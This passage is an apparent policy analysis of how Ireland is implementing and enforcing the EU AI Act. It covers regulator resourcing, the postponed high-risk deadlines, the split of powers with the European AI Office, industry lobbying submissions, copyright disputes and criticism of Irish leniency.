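Lynch and Davis suggest that the Office's role in helping sector regulators get access to expertise may be intended to meet the AI Act's resource requirement. This seems unlikely to be enough on its own. The Act requires authorities to have enough expert staff "permanently available", and 15 authorities sharing a small pool of specialists could end up competing for the same people.

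Fines go to the state, so they will not help pay for enforcement, and regulators have no financial reason to impose them. But to fine a company, a regulator has to bear its own costs, contract with the adjudicator, and then go to the High Court, whether or not the company appeals. A regulator with a tight budget therefore has a financial reason to settle for a contravention notice, even where a fine would be justified.

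### Postponing the deadlines

In its 2024 submission, Ibec asked the government to set up the authorities so that Ireland could meet the AI Act's timelines. In March 2026 Technology Ireland, Ibec's association for technology companies, joined almost 50 industry bodies in asking for AI Act deadlines to be postponed. Ireland could build its enforcement system on time by itself, but only the EU institutions could postpone the dates when companies' obligations begin.

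The Commission had already proposed a delay in November 2025, on the grounds that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. The industry statement came four months afterwards, so it cannot have prompted the proposal, although it may have put pressure on lawmakers to agree. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June, which left formal adoption by the member states in the Council. Lynch and Davis give the new dates:

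| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The deal also removed AI-enabled machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules and added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

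Having 16 more months to prepare recruitment or credit-scoring systems helps companies more than anything Ireland could have given them in the 2026 Act. Job applicants and borrowers have to wait 16 months longer for the protections. Irish regulators gain time to hire but have less to enforce in the meantime. Inspectors can serve contravention notices for six articles of the AI Act. Five concern high-risk systems and, under the new dates, do not apply before December 2027. The sixth, which covers transparency, applies earlier.

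## Ireland as host to the large technology companies

Google, Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, TikTok and X have their European headquarters or main EU subsidiary in Dublin, and Apple's is in Cork. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, also serve EU customers through Dublin subsidiaries. People elsewhere in Europe therefore have an interest in how Ireland regulates technology. But the AI Act gives Ireland much less power over these companies than the GDPR does.

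### The lead regulator under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. For most of the large technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A French user can complain about Meta to the French authority, but the Irish authority normally leads the investigation and drafts the decision. Authorities in the other countries concerned then have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree with the Irish authority, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, makes a binding decision.

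In 2023 the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish data protection authority in a case about Meta's transfers of personal data to the United States. The Irish authority had proposed to make Meta suspend the transfers but not to fine it. Several other authorities objected, the board agreed with them, and the Irish authority then fined Meta €1.2 billion. Other countries can therefore overrule Ireland through the board, but usually only after Ireland has investigated and written a draft decision. Until then, they can take only temporary measures in urgent cases.

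### Who can act under the AI Act

EU lawmakers modelled the AI Act's enforcement on product-safety law, so it has no lead authority. Each country's authorities deal with the products on their own market, wherever the manufacturer has its headquarters. If a French authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the rules and the provider does not fix it, the authority can order the system off the French market. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a banned practice. If nobody objects, authorities in the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If somebody does, the Commission decides whether the French measure was justified.

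France could therefore start a process that ends with a Dublin-based company withdrawing a product from the whole EU, even if no Irish regulator has investigated it. Ireland would still matter, because the company's EU staff and records may be in Dublin. The French authority can ask its Irish counterpart for information or help, and a slow reply could delay the case.

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models through its European AI Office, as Lynch and Davis explain. Microsoft pointed out in its 2024 submission to the Department that the Office can also supervise a system that runs on such a model if the same company develops both, as most of the big chatbot companies do. Microsoft called it "crucial" to separate the responsibilities of national and EU authorities clearly. This was a reasonable concern, because the 2024 text did not expressly stop national authorities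 from supervising the same system.

The Commission proposed to settle this in the digital omnibus on AI by making the European AI Office solely responsible for such systems, except for AI in regulated products. The office would also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Lynch and Davis do not mention this transfer of powers in their June 2026 summary of the deal, so it is unclear how much of it lawmakers kept. If they kept most of it, Irish regulators have only a small role in supervising the main products of the companies that make Ireland important.

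Suppose an American company trains its own model, runs a chatbot on it, and sells the chatbot across the EU through a subsidiary in Dublin. Who can act depends on what goes wrong:

| Problem | Who can act |
|---|---|
| The company does not publish a summary of the data it used to train the model | The European AI Office |
| The chatbot does not tell people that they are talking to a machine | The European AI Office, and possibly national authorities, depending on the final omnibus text |
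| A start-up builds its own chatbot on the company's model and makes the same mistake | National authorities in each country where the start-up's chatbot is available |
| An employer adapts the chatbot to rank job applicants and breaks the high-risk rules, once they apply | National authorities; in Ireland, the Workplace Relations Commission |
| The company misuses personal data from conversations | The Irish Data Protection Commission leads, with the other data protection authorities |

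Ireland has its largest role in the last case, under the GDPR. Italy's data protection authority began investigating ChatGPT before OpenAI had a European headquarters. OpenAI had established itself in Ireland by the time the investigation closed in December 2024, so the Italian authority passed the file to the Irish authority to deal with any continuing infringements.

### Ireland as a "regulatory hub"

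Ibec devoted an annex of its 2024 paper to Ireland's role in regulating technology, which it saw as an asset. It described Ireland as the lead regulator for all EU citizens in data protection, cybersecurity and online content, but acknowledged in a footnote that the Commission and others also have powers in these areas. It argued that leadership in regulation attracts investment, citing a 2021 study by the law firm William Fry and the research company Amárach. It also thought Ireland could influence rules that countries outside the EU might later copy.

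Ibec wanted Ireland to "further embrace" this role. It proposed that regulators write a joint national strategy for AI regulation, which would act as an "investment signal", and report regularly on progress. It also wanted a government-wide plan for influencing AI rules and standards abroad, with industry closely involved in writing the standards. It identified Ireland's presidency of the Council of the EU, which began in July 2026 and lasts six months, as one opportunity.

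Ireland leads on data protection because the GDPR gives it that role, but the AI Act gives it no equivalent role, which weakens the hub argument. Ireland could still attract companies with clear guidance, a good regulatory sandbox or competent staff, but so could any other member state.

In the same annex, Ibec welcomed the government's support for the "country-of-origin principle", under which a company that sells digital services across the EU follows the rules of the country where it is established. Ibec did not ask for the principle to apply to the AI Act. LinkedIn came closer to asking for this, calling the principle a "central consideration" in deciding which authorities Ireland should have. But Ireland could not have introduced the principle by choosing particular authorities, since regulators in other countries get their powers from the AI Act.

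### Overlapping rules, trade secrets and safety tests

Ibec's complaints were about how the rules interact. Some businesses would have to answer to more than one regulator. For example, a recruitment tool that processes personal data comes under both the GDPR and the AI Act, so two Irish authorities could ask for similar documents. Ibec wanted the government to look for overlaps and conflicts between EU digital laws, or to encourage the Commission to do so.

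Some of this duplication has a purpose. The Law Society of Ireland (2024), the solicitors' professional body, pointed out that a data protection assessment typically focuses on privacy, whereas the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment covers a much wider range of rights. It suggested doing the two in parallel where they overlap, which would save companies work while keeping both checks.

Ibec also worried that the AI Act could expose trade secrets, because it requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Ibec wanted protection for confidential business information, and asked regulators to accept that nobody can feasibly disclose and summarise everything on the open web. Its practical point is reasonable, since a list of billions of web pages would help almost nobody, and a company's choice of data can be commercially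 valuable.

If an AI company's summary of its training data is too vague, a songwriter cannot tell whether the company used her work, so she cannot ask for payment or check whether it respected her refusal. EU copyright law generally allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Hot Press's *Motion to protect copyright of Irish artists* reports on a campaign over this kind of use, and IMRO's *Music creator organisations welcome Dáil support for stronger AI copyright protections* includes the complaint that there has been "no transparency, no compensation and no opt out". The Law Society wanted Ireland's system to reflect the AI Act's transparency requirements fully. However, the Commission provides the template for the summary and the European AI Office enforces the requirement, so Irish regulators do not decide how detailed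 a summary must be.

Ibec's request on safety testing was also a matter for Brussels. It wanted the European AI Office and the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States to recognise each other's work, so that a company's testing or documentation of a model for one would be treated as equivalent by the others. It thought Ireland could promote such an agreement because of its closeness to both countries. Microsoft made the weaker request that implementation of the AI Act align with international standards and with the institutes' joint work on evaluations.

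Mutual recognition could save a good deal of effort, because few people can test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and repeating an identical test three times makes little sense. But the tests may not be identical. The British and American institutes test models largely by agreement with the companies, while the European AI Office has to establish whether a company has met its legal obligations. The Office could use an institute's results as evidence, but automatic equivalence would let bodies outside the EU decide part of that question.

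### Ibec, its technology association and two large companies

Technology Ireland's submission adds little independent support for Ibec's. It repeats most of Ibec's text, including the passages on trade secrets and mutual recognition, and Technology Ireland says it wishes to "support and echo" Ibec's priorities. The main addition is a passage on start-ups and small firms. Technology Ireland wanted them to see the AI Act as a help to innovation.

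Microsoft recommended the single-authority version of the hybrid model in almost the same words Ibec used for it. The two organisations' papers also share wording on redesignating testing organisations and on assessing overlaps between digital laws. Microsoft's paper is dated 12 July 2024, four days before Ibec's, but the dates do not establish who wrote the shared passages first.

Ibec's hub-and-spoke version, by contrast, resembles IBM's. Ibec did not choose between the two, perhaps to accommodate companies that disagreed.

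LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, preferred a fully centralised model, at least at first. It argued that AI expertise was too scarce to divide among regulators and that different authorities would interpret the rules differently. Unlike Ibec, it also asked for enforcement to start only after regulators had given companies enough guidance.

Ireland chose 15 authorities, so neither Microsoft nor LinkedIn got the structure it wanted. This is some evidence that the largest technology companies did not dictate Ireland's system, although they may have cared more about the EU rules for AI models than about how Ireland divided work among its regulators.

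### The criticism that Ireland is too lenient

Critics think Ireland is reluctant to regulate technology companies because it depends on them. The Irish Times reported on 24 November 2026 that music-industry witnesses before a parliamentary committee had attributed Ireland's "light touch" reputation to this dependence. James Geoghegan, a member of parliament for Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, called a music-industry spokesman's remarks "fairly charged". The committee planned to question the Department of Enterprise about the matter.

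Ireland depends economically on the large technology companies it hosts. According to figures in Ibec's submission, the country's information and communications technology sector employed 90,766 people in 2019, slightly more than half of them at foreign-owned firms. A small number of multinationals also pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax. This gives the government a motive for leniency, but neither that motive nor Ireland's reputation shows that its regulators are lenient in practice. There is hardly any enforcement record on AI, because most Irish regulators got their full enforcement powers only on 31 July 2026. The GDPR record is longer but ambiguous. Ireland has issued a very large fine against Meta, but it did so because other countries insisted.

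The music industry wants AI companies to pay for the songs they use. In July 2026 Danny O'Donoghue, the singer of the band The Script, went to parliament to accuse the companies of theft "on an industrial scale", as The Irish Times' *The Script singer accuses AI companies of copyright theft* (2026) reports. The Dáil, the lower house, then unanimously adopted an opposition motion on protecting artists' copyright, according to Hot Press. The motion did not itself change the law.

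This grievance is mainly about copyright and the training of models, so stricter Irish enforcement of the AI Act would do little to address it. A committee had already heard in February that EU laws were "clearly inadequate" to protect creators, according to The Irish Times' *EU laws ‘clearly inadequate’ to protect creators’ IP, Oireachtas committee hears* (2026). Ireland has more influence here as a member state than as a regulator. IMRO, which represents songwriters and composers, and two other groups called on Ireland to use its Council presidency to promote creators' rights. Ibec had hoped the same presidency would strengthen Ireland's influence. Not all of the music industry rejects Ibec's language. IRMA, the recorded-music association, asked for Irish legislation that was both "innovation-friendly and respectful of rightsholders".

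Irish politicians have not argued publicly for leniency. In earlier remarks reported by the news site Gript, Geoghegan said Ireland was "uniquely placed" to lead the European debate and warned against adopting the companies' products in a "wild west manner". When the Bill was published in June, enterprise minister Peter Burke said it gave regulators the "investigative and sanctions tools they need" (quoted by Lynch and Davis).

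The parliamentary committee on AI disputed that strict rules drive companies away. It cited the GDPR, which it thought had given companies clarity without deterring investment, according to William Fry. Witnesses from Research Ireland, the state research funder, said companies would follow European standards rather than maintain separate products for different markets.

That argument works well for EU rules but less well for Irish enforcement. A company that wants European customers has to accept the GDPR, but it can choose its lead regulator by choosing which country to put its headquarters in. Ireland therefore has some reason to worry that strict enforcement of the GDPR would send companies elsewhere. It has much less reason to worry about this under the AI Act. If a company moved from Dublin to Amsterdam, Irish regulators could still act against the AI systems it sold in Ireland, and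 the European AI Office would still supervise its models.

Regulators can also become lenient without political pressure. The Law Society warned of "regulatory capture", in which regulation comes to serve companies rather than the public. Much of the technical expertise is in a few private firms that pay far more than a regulator can, so an authority without its own specialists may have to rely on the industry's. The risk is greater when a country is "spreading the burden widely", as The Irish Times (2026) put it in an August editorial headline, because each of the 15 authorities needs people who can question what a company tells them. Ibec's request for well-resourced regulators would help its critics on this point too.
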